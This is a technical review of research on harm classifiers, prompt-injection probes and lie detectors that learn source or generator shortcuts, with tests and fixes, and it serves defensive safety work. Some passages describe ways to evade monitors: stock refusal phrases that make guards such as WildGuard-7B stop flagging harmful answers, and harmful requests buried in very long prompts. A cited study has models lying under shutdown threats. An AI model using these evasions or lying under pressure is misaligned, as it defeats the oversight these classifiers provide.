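GPT-4, GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS wrote 1,330 harmless texts and no hateful ones, so a classifier trained on texts from this collection could learn that anything in their style is safe. It would then probably miss hateful text from the same models if someone bypassed their safeguards or retrained GPT-OSS, whose weights anyone can download.

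Becker and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to label the texts. In a hand-checked sample, it caught 92% of the hateful texts, but 21% of those it called hateful were harmless. Since it errs mostly towards finding hate, the zero counts for hateful texts are probably close to the truth. The harmless counts are less reliable. In a random sample of 100 GPT-4 outputs, it labelled 17 refusals as harmless text. Only 38% of GPT-4's outputs were labelled harmless, so if that sample is typical, nearly half of those are refusals. A classifier trained on them might learn that apologies are harmless, which would be of little use on a social media platform.

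GPT-5-nano produced no hate speech in the study, so detectors' recall on its hate speech cannot be measured. Becker and colleagues nevertheless conclude that detectors do significantly worse on newer models "such as GPT4 or GPT5". Their evidence about missed hate speech can only come from GPT-4 and the other models that produced some.

### Are new models and human writers harder to judge?

Shen and colleagues tested eight hate speech detectors on text from each generator and on the human posts in Measuring Hate Speech. Several of the detectors were trained on human-written posts. Becker and colleagues later repeated the comparison on the original HateBenchSet with new thresholds. The table shows results for Google's Perspective and for TweetHate, an open detector trained on tweets.

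| Author of the text | Share hateful | Perspective, 2025 | TweetHate, 2025 | Perspective, 2026 | TweetHate, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 72% | 0.878 | 0.840 | 0.933 | 0.909 |
| Vicuna | 62% | 0.885 | 0.949 | 0.919 | 0.951 |
| Baichuan2 | 45% | 0.855 | 0.917 | 0.709 | 0.755 |
| Dolly2 | 36% | 0.809 | 0.787 | 0.754 | 0.703 |
| GPT-4 | 31% | 0.621 | 0.824 | 0.613 | 0.746 |
| OPT | 27% | 0.715 | 0.731 | 0.593 | 0.579 |
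| People | – | 0.679 | 0.742 | 0.484 | 0.663 |

The two studies calculate F1 differently. Shen and colleagues average the F1 for hateful text with the F1 for harmless text, which makes the result less sensitive to how common hate is. Becker and colleagues appear to use only the F1 for hateful text, judging by their precision and recall figures. In the 2026 columns, scores closely track the share of hateful texts, so that share may explain much of the apparent difference between generators.

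In the 2025 results, GPT-4's text still stands out as hard for Perspective, whose F1 dropped from 0.878 on GPT-3.5's text to 0.621 on GPT-4's. The cause seems to be swearing. GPT-4 used profanity in 53% of its harmless texts, compared with 17% for GPT-3.5, sometimes to praise a group emphatically. Perspective's accuracy on harmless texts fell from 81.5% to 46.3%, but its F1 implies that it still caught nearly all of GPT-4's hateful texts. TweetHate's F1 fell by only 0.016, which also suggests that the problem lies in how particular detectors treat swearing.

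All eight detectors did worse on human posts than on generated text, with F1 0.12 to 0.24 lower than on HateBenchSet as a whole, even though many had trained on human posts. If only familiarity with the source mattered, those detectors should have done better on human posts. Shen and colleagues found that the human posts were more varied than the generated ones. The two collections also had different annotators and labelling rules, which could have made the labels harder to match on one of them.

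Training on generated examples therefore can't explain all of a classifier's drop in score from generated to human text. Zhang and colleagues tested nine general language models with only a short instruction and no fine-tuning on PersonaHate, which gives a rough idea of how much of the drop would have happened anyway. The median model scored about 0.12 higher on HateBenchSet than on the three human-written benchmarks. For BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa-v3 trained on PersonaHate, the gap was 0.15 to 0.18, so about 0.03 to 0.06 might come from training on generated text.

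The estimated effect of generated training data depends on the baseline. Detectors trained on human text had gaps of only 0.06 to 0.09, so the effect looks about twice as large against them as against the general models. But those detectors learned from the same kinds of platform as the human benchmarks, which should raise their scores on human text. The general models are the fairer baseline, although their results vary widely and one did slightly better on the human posts.

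Human-written training data also contains shortcuts. Shen and colleagues masked one word at a time to see which words most affected the three detectors they examined, and "gay" had the largest effect on all three. In one of Becker and colleagues' tests, Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people and wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones. They attribute this to their choice of threshold, because the problem did not appear in the original results. Even so, replacing generated examples with human ones would not guarantee that a classifier learns the harm.

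### Replacing only the harmful examples

Deshpande and colleagues tested training sets that combine generated harmful examples with the original harmless ones. They generated the harmful examples with OLMo-2-7B, an open model, using either ordinary prompting or activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations during generation to push the text towards a trait such as toxicity. They then fine-tuned another language model, Mistral-7B, as a classifier on each set and tested it on the original data, where recognising OLMo's writing could not help.

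The study covers four faults in text: toxicity, invented facts (hallucination), excessive agreement with the user (sycophancy) and claims that a supplied document doesn't support (unfaithfulness). For each fault, the researchers tried 28 combinations of steering method and strength.

| Fault | AUROC, original examples | AUROC, prompted examples | AUROC, best steered examples | Steered runs that beat prompting |
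|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.991 | 2 of 28 |
| Sycophancy | 0.944 | 0.739 | 0.781 | 8 of 28 |
| Unfaithfulness | 0.768 | 0.620 | 0.697 | 19 of 28 |
| Toxicity | 0.926 | 0.836 | 0.814 | 0 of 28 |

Steering beat prompting in 29 of the 112 runs, and never for toxicity. The "best steered" column somewhat overstates steering's performance because it picks the highest of 28 test scores. Scores are lower than with the original examples for all four faults, though the drop is tiny for hallucination. Moving the threshold would not recover these losses.

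Toxicity is the most relevant case because its original examples are web text, whereas the data for the other three faults is mostly model-written answers. In training, every toxic example came from OLMo and every harmless one from the web. A classifier that had learned only to recognise OLMo would have an AUROC of about 0.5 on the test, where all the text is from the web. The steered runs scored between 0.77 and 0.81, so the classifiers had learned a good deal about toxicity even though they could have labelled every training example by its source alone.

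The rest of the loss has several possible causes. Steering barely made the text more toxic, so the classifier probably learned from some mild examples wrongly labeled toxic. It may also have relied partly on OLMo's style. The study has no version with harmless texts written by OLMo, which would have separated these explanations.

Stronger steering also changed the text in ways unrelated to the fault. Answers from the 7-billion-parameter model mostly became shorter, while those from a 32-billion-parameter version became longer. In seven of the eight combinations of model and fault, the answers became more alike. Because only the harmful examples were steered, a classifier could learn to detect any of these changes instead of the fault.

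For hallucination, raising the strength of one steering method from 0.6 to 0.7 lowered the classifier's AUROC from 0.941 to 0.653. The steered answers became much shorter and less coherent as the strength increased. The classifier may have learned to detect short or garbled answers, which would not help it detect fluent falsehoods, though the researchers did not test this directly.

For sycophancy and unfaithfulness, classifiers tended to be worse when trained on examples from the settings that a judge model rated most successful at producing the fault. A score combining success, coherence and diversity was a better guide, but it correlated only moderately with AUROC.

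Deshpande and colleagues warn that classifiers trained on steered text may overfit to its artifacts and fail on real content, and they recommend testing on independent real harmful examples before deployment. Their results also suggest keeping the original harmful examples when adding generated ones. When they did this, the classifier performed about as well as one trained on the original data alone, even if the generated text was poorly steered. In their main experiments they replaced the originals, because adding to them hid the differences between good and bad generated text.

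## Do prompt filters and activation probes learn which dataset an example came from?

Prompt filters can learn to recognise datasets, and many do much worse on datasets they weren't trained on. Recognising the dataset is a likely reason, but no experiment has shown how much of the drop in performance it causes. Some filters trained entirely on generated conversations have worked well on human writing, and in the clearest case one generator wrote both the harmful and the harmless conversations.

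### How a probe is trained

At each layer, a language model represents every token of a text as a list of numbers called activations. Llama-3.1-8B uses 4,096 numbers per token. To train a probe, a developer runs labelled prompts through the model, saves the activations from one layer and fits a small classifier to them, leaving the model unchanged. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and flags the prompt if the total exceeds a threshold. On long texts, a probe can average over all the tokens or learn which ones to give the most weight.

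An activation probe is the text equivalent of a small head on CLIP's frozen features. It needs very little extra compute, because a chatbot has to compute its activations anyway. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) found that their probe performed about as well as medium-sized language models with roughly a millionth of the compute.

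### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin trained probes on 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts range from plain requests for harmful information to instructions hidden in documents that an AI agent reads. The harmless ones include emails from Enron and everyday requests to chatbots.

Ordinary cross-validation shuffles all the prompts together, trains on four fifths of them and tests on the rest, so the training set contains prompts from every dataset in the test set. Leave-one-dataset-out testing instead trains on all the datasets except one, tests on that one, and repeats this for each dataset. Fomin merged two similar datasets, which left 17 rounds.

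| Model supplying the activations | AUROC, ordinary cross-validation | AUROC, left-out datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

With Llama, the chance that a random harmless prompt scores above a random malicious one rises from 0.4% to 8.8%.

Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so recognising any of these 11 is enough to determine the label. But the probes also did worse on left-out datasets that contain both classes. The table shows Llama's results for the six datasets that have their own official test sets.

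| Dataset | Share malicious | Accuracy, dataset in training | Accuracy, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The two accuracy columns use different samples of each dataset, so small differences between them mean little. The 25-point drop for Jayavibhav is too large to attribute to sampling.

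Some of the lost accuracy comes from the choice of threshold. The best threshold for a left-out dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73, and a developer could not know it in advance. Changing the threshold would not recover all of the lost accuracy, because the AUROC within single mixed datasets ranged from 0.655 to 0.994.

Leaving out a dataset also removes its content from training, so this test can't distinguish a probe that learned a shortcut from one that saw too few similar examples. AdvBench and HarmBench, for example, both consist of harmful requests. The probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench's prompts when only AdvBench was missing from training, and 42.8% of HarmBench's when only HarmBench was missing. When Fomin left out both at once, average accuracy on the two fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. Part of that drop must come from the probe having seen few similar requests.

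The collection also mixes human writing, such as the Enron emails, with generated text, such as the WildJailbreak prompts, and Fomin does not compare the two. The results therefore concern the source of a prompt in general, including its topic, format and collection method, as well as any traces of a generator.

### The retention score

Fomin trained another classifier to name the dataset that each prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. Its inputs came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts activations into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept, such as role-play. A classifier that used the raw activations instead was still right 89.1% of the time.

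A harm probe could therefore recognise the dataset, but that doesn't mean it does. To look for signs of this, Fomin measured how much each feature's weight in the harm probe depends on any one dataset. If feature j has weight w_j in the full probe and w_j^(−i) in a probe trained without dataset i, its retention score is

r_j = the smallest value of w_j^(−i) / w_j over all datasets i.

Suppose there are three datasets, and two features each have a weight of 2.0 in the full probe.

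| Training data | Weight of feature A | Weight of feature B |
|---|---|---|
| All three datasets | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Without the emails | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Without the chatbot requests | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Without the role-play prompts | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| **Retention score** | 1.7/2.0 = 0.85 | 0.4/2.0 = 0.20 |

Feature A keeps most of its weight whichever dataset is left out. Feature B loses most of its weight when the emails are left out, so it may be detecting something about emails instead of malice. Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its score is below 0.5.

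By this definition, 28% of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts on Llama, and 44% on Gemma. The figure depends heavily on the cut-off. On Llama, a cut-off of 0.3 would lower it to 14%, and one of 0.7 would raise it to 56%.

A low retention score also doesn't prove that a feature is a shortcut. Mosscap, which contributed six of Llama's 14 shortcuts, consists of attempts to make a chatbot reveal a password. Almost no other prompts in the collection do this, so even a feature that correctly detected these attempts would lose its weight without Mosscap. But every Mosscap prompt also comes with the same system instructions, which a probe could recognise without detecting the attempt, and the score would be low in that case too.

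Removing the 14 features changed the average AUROC on mixed datasets by only 0.1 percentage points. Fomin suggests that other features carry the same information, and so does not claim that the shortcuts cause the drop on left-out datasets.

Fomin also removed the 16 directions in Llama's activations that best identified an example's dataset. Accuracy on left-out datasets fell by 1.75 points on average, whereas removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. The effect varied widely, from a gain of 21 points on one dataset to a loss of 34 on another. Information about source and harm therefore seems to overlap, which makes it hard to remove one without damaging the other.

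### Probes that respond to phrasing

Changing the harm while keeping the wording tests more directly what a probe has learned. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) did this in *False Sense of Security* with probes trained on one malicious dataset and one harmless one, so an example's source always revealed its label. The probes were over 98% accurate on new prompts from the same two datasets. On unfamiliar malicious prompts, they detected between 0% and 31% of HarmBench and between 0.4% and 43% of AdvBench, depending on the language model and the training data.

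The researchers then had GPT-4o make malicious prompts harmless while keeping their grammar and length, such as changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of the edited prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o paraphrased the edited prompts, that rose to between 83% and 100%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes relied on the phrasing of malicious prompts. The probes also relied on individual words, and wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of a set of harmless questions such as how to "kill" a Python process.

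The paraphrasing result has another possible explanation. The harmless training prompts in that test came from Alpaca, a dataset generated by an earlier OpenAI model, so GPT-4o's paraphrases may have looked harmless partly because they resembled that model's writing. Paraphrasing the original harmful prompts in the same way would help separate the two explanations, because a probe that had learned the generator's style would start to classify those as harmless too.

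More varied training data seems to help. On Llama-3.1-8B, Wang and colleagues' probes caught 15% or 42% of AdvBench prompts, depending on the training set, while Fomin's caught 91% after training on 16 other datasets. However, those 16 included HarmBench, whose prompts are similar to AdvBench's, so training on similar prompts may explain much of the improvement.

### Probes trained on generated conversations

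McKenzie and colleagues trained probes entirely on generated text and got much better results on unfamiliar data. Their probes detect "high-stakes" conversations, in which a chatbot's answer could lead to significant harm, such as requests for medical advice. They tested the probes on six other datasets, including medical notes, doctor-patient conversations, and hostile prompts that people wrote to test chatbots. People wrote the text in five of the six. The average AUROC was above 0.91.

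How the researchers built the training data may explain part of this. GPT-4o wrote both the high-stakes and the low-stakes examples, so traces of its writing style didn't help predict the label. When the researchers just asked for examples, GPT-4o relied too much on particular words to show how serious a situation was, so they had it first invent a wide range of situations and then write messages about each one in different tones, lengths, languages and styles. They discarded examples whose stakes were ambiguous. They also used a classifier that only counts words to remove examples whose label was easy to predict from words such as "minor" or "trivial".

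This did not remove every shortcut. The probe classified a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but no longer did so when the researchers deleted "emergency".

The test was also easier than real use. GPT-4o labelled both the training and test conversations, so a probe could do well by learning what GPT-4o labels as high stakes, although the researchers found that people largely agreed with its labels. They also removed ambiguous conversations from the test sets and balanced the two classes. Even so, with the threshold set to flag 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes ones, and the best language-model classifier caught 55%.

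High stakes may also be an unusually easy concept to transfer. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on conversations from four generators to detect high-stakes situations, harmful replies, and replies that follow the user's instructions. Each generator wrote examples of both classes. In one test, Checkervarty left the kind of conversation used for testing out of the training set and measured how much of the usual gain in AUROC remained.

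| What the probe detects | Gain remaining, generated training data | Gain remaining, real training data |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 95% | 95% |
| Harmful replies | 90% | 76% |
| Following instructions | about 67% | 51% |

The order is the same for generated and real training data, so the difference comes mainly from the concept, not the generator. The choice of generator also had almost no effect on the probes' final AUROC. A developer who wants to detect harmful replies should therefore expect somewhat worse transfer than McKenzie and colleagues found, even with data prepared with equal care.

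Neither study trained a comparison probe with generated examples in one class and human writing in the other, so we can't say how much of the good transfer comes from using one generator for both classes. I think it probably matters, because Wang and colleagues' probes failed badly when each class had its own source, but they also studied a different concept with different data.

Adding 32 real labelled conversations from the same collection as the test data significantly improved McKenzie and colleagues' probes. Even with 256 real examples, probes trained on both real and generated data did better than probes trained on the real examples alone.

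### Lie detectors trained on a model's own lies

Lie detectors for chatbots often train on lies that people or other models wrote. Such a detector may learn features of those texts that are missing when the chatbot itself lies. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026, published by Anthropic) tested whether this mismatch explains why lie detectors transfer badly.

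The researchers put open models in 12 settings that tend to produce lies, such as playing a company's spokesperson or being threatened with shutdown for doing too well at chess. To check that a false answer was a lie and not a mistake, they compared it with the model's answer to a neutral version of the question. GPT-5 then reviewed the labels and changed about a quarter of them. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied, training on half the types of lie and testing on the other half.

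On the types of lie used in training, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On new types it was only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the original model without fine-tuning. Training on a model's own lies was not enough to make the detector transfer to new types. It might still work better than training on lies from other sources, but the study does not report a matched comparison.

Traces of the generator probably do not explain this failure, because the same models produced both the lies and the truthful answers. The detectors could have learned other shortcuts from the settings. In the chess setting, for instance, the example lie follows a threat of shutdown but the truthful example does not, so a detector could learn to recognise the threat. Hopkins and colleagues found that transfer depended on how similar two settings looked. A detector trained on false claims of being unable to draw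 with text characters also worked on deliberately bad chess moves, but one trained on factual lies did not work on role-play.

Noisy labels may explain some of the loss. The researchers also suggest that a model may not have access to the reason for its own answer, in which case no training data could teach it to report that reason.

### From training data to real traffic

Google uses probes on its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested these probes on several kinds of data that differed from the training set. The harmless training prompts came from one Google product's traffic, and the harmless test prompts were coding requests from another. Even with this change, most of the probes wrongly flagged about 1% of the coding requests or fewer.

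Longer prompts hurt the probes' performance far more. The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens, built by combining a request with large amounts of code.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Learned weighting of tokens | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
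| Learned weighting, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest average over any 10 tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Averaging fails because a short harmful request barely changes the average score of a long input. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that each score +5, and the code around it has 900,000 tokens that each score −1. The average is about −0.999, almost the same as the −1 for the code alone. A probe that takes the highest average over a short stretch of text would still return +5.

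The probe could detect harm in short prompts, but its way of combining tokens hid the harm in long ones. A test that compared only the short training prompts with the long test prompts might therefore have wrongly suggested that the probe had learned to recognise its training data. Changing the probe's design mostly fixed its failure on long prompts, without any long training examples. Training on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

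Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, whose approach HaloGuard follows, provide evidence about false alarms on real traffic. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a language model without refusal training to write harmful and harmless examples from their rules, then added translations and paraphrases. They also added harmless text collected by contractors, but no conversations from Anthropic's users.

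The first prototype, which was designed to prioritize blocking harm over avoiding false alarms, refused about 44% of traffic to Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot. The researchers then wrote more rules about harmless content, expanded the training data and reset the thresholds, partly using WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points.

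In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) generated data with the same recipe and again set thresholds on WildChat. Their final system, which combines a probe with a fine-tuned language model, flagged 0.05% of real traffic during a month-long trial. Some of those flags may have been correct, so the false refusal rate was at most 0.05%. The new design probably explains only part of the improvement, because the researchers' own version of the earlier design refused just 0.073%.

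These results show that a classifier trained largely on generated text can let almost all ordinary human conversations through, at least once its developers have set the threshold using real ones. They are much weaker evidence about missed harm. If the contractors' text was human writing and appeared only in the harmless class, a classifier could learn to treat human writing as a sign of safety, which would lower both its false refusals and its recall on harmful requests that people wrote. Both systems blocked most of the harmful requests that human testers tried, so an extreme version of this fault is unlikely, but a refusal rate on ordinary traffic could not reveal a milder one.

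## How can a developer find the shortcut and remove it?

A developer has to vary harm and source separately to find out whether a harm classifier relies on the generator, which ordinary test sets rarely do. Four tests do this, and only one of them needs real harmful examples. Most remedies are meant to make examples from every source equally likely to be harmful.

### Cross harm with source

The crossed test uses four groups of examples: real harmful, real harmless, generated harmful, and generated harmless. The developer records how often the classifier flags each group.

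Suppose a developer tests three image classifiers on 1,000 images. The first relies partly on a generator trace. The second has a coverage gap, because a fifth of the harmful test images show kinds of harm missing from its training set. The third is sound. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Test images | Number | Flagged by the trace classifier | Flagged by the gap classifier | Flagged by the sound classifier |
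|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated, harmful | 400 | 98% | 82% | 90% |
| Real, harmful | 100 | 59% | 82% | 90% |
| Generated, harmless | 100 | 43% | 2% | 10% |
| Real, harmless | 400 | 2% | 2% | 10% |
| **Overall accuracy** | 1,000 | **90%** | **90%** | **90%** |

Overall accuracy is identical and F1 is nearly so (0.90, 0.89 and 0.90), so neither distinguishes the classifiers. Results for the separate groups do. The trace classifier flags generated images far more often than real ones, whether or not they are harmful. The gap classifier misses the same share of harm in both sources. Splitting the harmful images by kind would explain these misses, because the gap classifier catches 98% of the familiar kinds but only 18% of the missing ones.

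The harmless groups matter as much as the harmful ones because they help show whether a classifier has learned a trace. Suppose the developer had made the generated test images from the same prompts as the training set, so that they lacked the same kinds of harm. The gap classifier would then catch 98% of generated harm and 82% of real harm, as if it had learned a trace. But it would still flag only 2% of harmless images from either source, while the trace classifier flags 43% of harmless generated images.

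The developer should also calculate AUROC on the real images alone. In the earlier example with graded evidence, it is about 0.965 no matter how strongly source predicts the label, because source shifts every real image's score by the same amount. A classifier that had learned only the source would get 0.5. The classifier in the example needs its features reweighted, while one that learned only the source needs new training data.

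Recall measured on a small group is imprecise. With 100 harmful photographs, the margin of error is up to 10 percentage points, which is too wide to tell 82% from 90% reliably. Four hundred photographs would be enough to tell them apart.

This test can't distinguish a trace from a style difference, because either one makes the classifier respond to source. It also covers only the generators included in it. UnsafeBench already contains all four groups, so a developer could run the test on it by reporting recall and false alarms for each source instead of F1.

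### Leave out one generator at a time

A developer can estimate how well a classifier will work on a new generator's output by retraining it without one current generator's examples, testing it on that generator's harmful and harmless output, and repeating this for each generator. If recall on one generator's output falls from, say, 92% to 60% when its examples are removed from the training set, the classifier may have depended on something about that generator, or it may have had too few examples left to train on. To check which, the developer should compare it with a classifier retrained without the same number of randomly chosen examples.

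Leaving out a generator removes its subjects and style along with its traces, so a drop in recall doesn't show which of these the classifier depended on. Fomin describes two further limits of leaving out datasets, which also apply to generators. If the remaining sources resemble the one left out, the test understates how much performance will drop in use. If the sources don't resemble real traffic, the result can be wrong in either direction. Models from one family can leave very similar traces, so leaving out the whole family is a better test than leaving out one version.

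The test also requires training the classifier once per generator. That takes minutes for a linear probe but could take too much compute for a large fine-tuned model. The test doesn't show how the classifier handles photographs unless the developer treats them as another source and leaves them out of training too.

### Change the trace and keep the content

For image classifiers, the most specific test of a trace is to add the decoder's pattern to harmless photographs. The developer passes each photograph through a generator's encoder and decoder, which barely changes the content, and compares the harm scores before and after. If most of the generated training images were harmful, a classifier that relies on the pattern should score the processed photographs higher than the originals.

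The developer should compare log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), rather than probabilities. A harmless photograph's probability of harm might rise only from 0.0001 to 0.001, but the same change in log-odds, 2.3, would move a borderline image from 0.30 to 0.81.

Encoding and decoding also blurs some fine detail, so the test needs a control, such as slight blurring or a round trip through a generator that supplied no training images. Even with a control, the test misses the traces left by denoising, along with style and composition. The developer could cover the denoising traces by adding a little noise and having the generator remove it, as Geng and colleagues did with aircraft, but this may change the content. The developer can't run the test with a generator whose encoder is not public. None of the harm classifier studies described so far ran this test.

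In text, which has no decoder pattern, a developer can instead insert wording typical of one source. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Refusal Looks Safe* with guards, which are classifiers that check chatbots' answers. Safety-tuned models often write the harmless answers in a guard's training set, while models without safety training write the harmful ones. Refusals then appear almost only among the harmless answers, so a guard may learn that a refusal means the answer is safe.

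Researchers added stock refusal phrases to 282 harmful answers without changing the rest of the text. At least one of three phrases made the guard WildGuard-7B stop flagging 37.7% of the answers, while three control sentences without a refusal did so for only 0.7%. WildGuard-7B had originally flagged 67.4% of the answers, so the phrases undid more than half of its correct detections. This shortcut is a readable phrase, but like a faint trace, it plausibly arises from using different generators for different labels.

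### Predict the label from the source alone

The cheapest test doesn't involve the classifier at all. For each source, the developer guesses whichever label is more common and counts how many training examples that gets right. If source s supplied h_s harmful examples and b_s harmless ones, out of N in total, the score is

(1/N) × the sum over all sources of max(h_s, b_s).

This is the accuracy a classifier could reach on the training set by recognising only the source. In the earlier worked example, it is 95% for the lopsided training set and 50% for the balanced one.

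The score depends on how finely the developer defines a source. In Muneer and Woo's million pairs, knowing only whether an image is generated gives the right label 60% of the time, while knowing which generator made it does so every time. Developers should therefore record the model, version, prompt template and later processing for every example. They should also calculate the score within each topic.

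The same count works for any other suspicious feature. Feng and colleagues counted how many refusals of harmful prompts had a harmful label in two training sets. They found none among the 10,651 refusals in WildGuardMix and 114 (0.6%) among the 19,750 in GR-Train.

A high score means a shortcut is available, but the harm classifier may not use it. The classifier may not detect the source, which the developer can check by training a small classifier to predict the source from the harm classifier's features. If it does detect the source, it may still rely on content, and only the crossed test or a change to the trace can show whether it does.

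### Balance each generator across the labels

If a developer rebalances the data so that every generator supplies harmful and harmless examples in the same proportions, both overall and within each topic, recognising the generator no longer helps the classifier predict harm. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) objects to rebalancing in general because it often requires knowing the exact distribution shift in advance, and real problems may contain many shortcuts. This objection holds for shortcuts nobody has noticed, but generators are an easier case because the developer knows which model made each example.

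The evidence from harm classifiers is indirect. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on examples of both classes from one generator, and the probes transferred well to human writing, but the study had no unbalanced version for comparison. Feng and colleagues compared guards with different training data. When they added refusal phrases to harmful answers, guards trained on WildGuardMix or GR-Train stopped flagging 16% to 38% of those answers. Two guards trained on data derived from Aegis2 stopped flagging only 5% to 6%, close to their results with the control sentences.

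Aegis2's developers added 5,200 generated harmless answers, many of which explain a risk or offer other help instead of just refusing. This probably helped, although the guards also differ in other ways. But adding harmless answers without refusals can only weaken the link between refusing and being harmless, not remove it. To remove it, a developer would also need enough harmful answers containing refusals that refusals are equally common in harmful and harmless answers.

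A developer can't balance a model's harmful and harmless texts if the model writes only harmless ones, as GPT-4 did for Becker and colleagues. The developer should then leave out that model's texts entirely, even though the classifier will learn nothing about the model's style.

### Pass real images through the generator

A developer who has photographs of both classes can pass them all through the same generator's encoder and decoder and train on the results. The decoder's pattern then appears equally often with each label. If only harmless photographs are available, processing them at least gives the classifier harmless images that carry the pattern, though style differences and denoising traces remain.

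The evidence for this remedy comes from deepfake detection, where researchers used such near-copies for the opposite purpose, to make detectors rely on the decoder's trace. The closest work on harm classifiers edits images instead. In *SafetyPairs*, Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025) used an image editor, FLUX.1 Kontext, to change only what made each real image unsafe, such as a weapon or an insulting gesture. An automatic check rejected 72% of the edits and the researchers rejected 23% of the rest, which leaves about 22 usable images per 100 attempts.

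They then trained linear heads on features from CLIP and other frozen networks, using 2 to 32 images per class. Adding the edited images to the safe class improved F1 and AUROC on withheld, unedited images.

However, only the safe image in each pair has been through the editor, so the editor's trace predicts "safe". The trace couldn't have helped on unedited test images, so the classifiers must have learned something useful about harm from the pairs. But on a platform full of edited pictures, the same classifiers might let harmful ones through. Editing an irrelevant detail in each unsafe image, such as the colour of a wall, would put the trace in both classes.

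### Use more generators

Adding more generators to the training set makes any one generator's trace less useful for classification, but this is only safe when the labels are balanced. The evidence that variety reduces reliance on particular traces comes from deepfake detectors. Using more generators also improved the performance of Zhang and colleagues' hate speech classifiers on human writing, though probably because the training data had better coverage.

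### Add real examples to both classes

Adding real examples can weaken the shortcut and fill coverage gaps, and it is the remedy best supported by research on harm classifiers. A few dozen real conversations improved McKenzie and colleagues' probes. ImageGuard and ShieldGemma 2 were both trained on mixtures of real and generated images, and ImageGuard did about equally well on real and generated collections.

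But adding real examples carelessly can create the shortcut. Suppose a developer has 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless generated images, so an image's source doesn't help predict its label. To make the set more realistic, the developer adds every available photograph, 1,000 harmless and 10 harmful. Photographs now make up 50% of the harmless class and 1% of the harmful class, so being a photograph has a weight of ln(0.50/0.0099), or about 3.9, towards "harmless". That is more than the 2.94 in the original worked example, where the classifier missed every unsafe photograph.

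Adding only 10 of the harmless photographs would have kept the weight at zero. The other 990 would be more useful in the test set for measuring false alarms.

When real examples of both classes are plentiful, generated ones may not be worth adding at all, as Geng and colleagues found with aircraft.

### Match length, format and compression

Some differences between sources come from how the developer handled the files, and these are easy to remove. The developer can crop all images to the same range of shapes, save them in the same format at randomly chosen quality settings, and select harmful and harmless texts of similar lengths. *No Safe Dose* cropped its real photographs to squares to match its generated images, although it trained image generators, not harm classifiers.

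Matching does not remove the generator's own traces. Photographs may still show signs of double compression. Sun and colleagues could identify a text's generator more than 90% of the time, even after removing the text's formatting or having another model paraphrase it. Length deserves particular attention when developers steer a generator towards harmful output, because Deshpande and colleagues found that steering changes length. None of these studies compared harm classifiers trained on matched and unmatched files, so the benefit of matching is unknown.

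### Repair a trained classifier

Retraining only the last layer on a small balanced set can remove the weight a classifier gives to an example's source. It can't add features the network never learned or make up for kinds of harm missing from the training data. Kirichenko and colleagues improved a toxic comment classifier with this method, but the shortcut there was the mention of a group. Nobody seems to have tested the method on a harm classifier that relied on signs of the generator.

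Feng and colleagues tried a different repair on seven guards. They left the weights unchanged and learned which attention heads and neurons to switch off. For this they used 300 cases in which a refusal phrase had changed a guard's verdict, plus ordinary examples to preserve the guard's normal behaviour. They switched off between 0.7% and 8.6% of these components. Before the repair, a refusal phrase at the start made a guard stop flagging 16.4% of harmful answers on average. Afterwards, the figure was 3.4%. The repair also worked when the phrase came later in the answer, and on other test sets.

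Average F1 hardly changed, but recall on unaltered answers rose from 71.6% to 76.7%, so precision must have fallen. Part of the improvement may come from guards flagging more of everything. Still, this is the most direct evidence that a developer can remove a shortcut from a finished harm classifier. The method requires the developer to know the shortcut and be able to insert it at will. For images, a round trip through the decoder might serve the same purpose.

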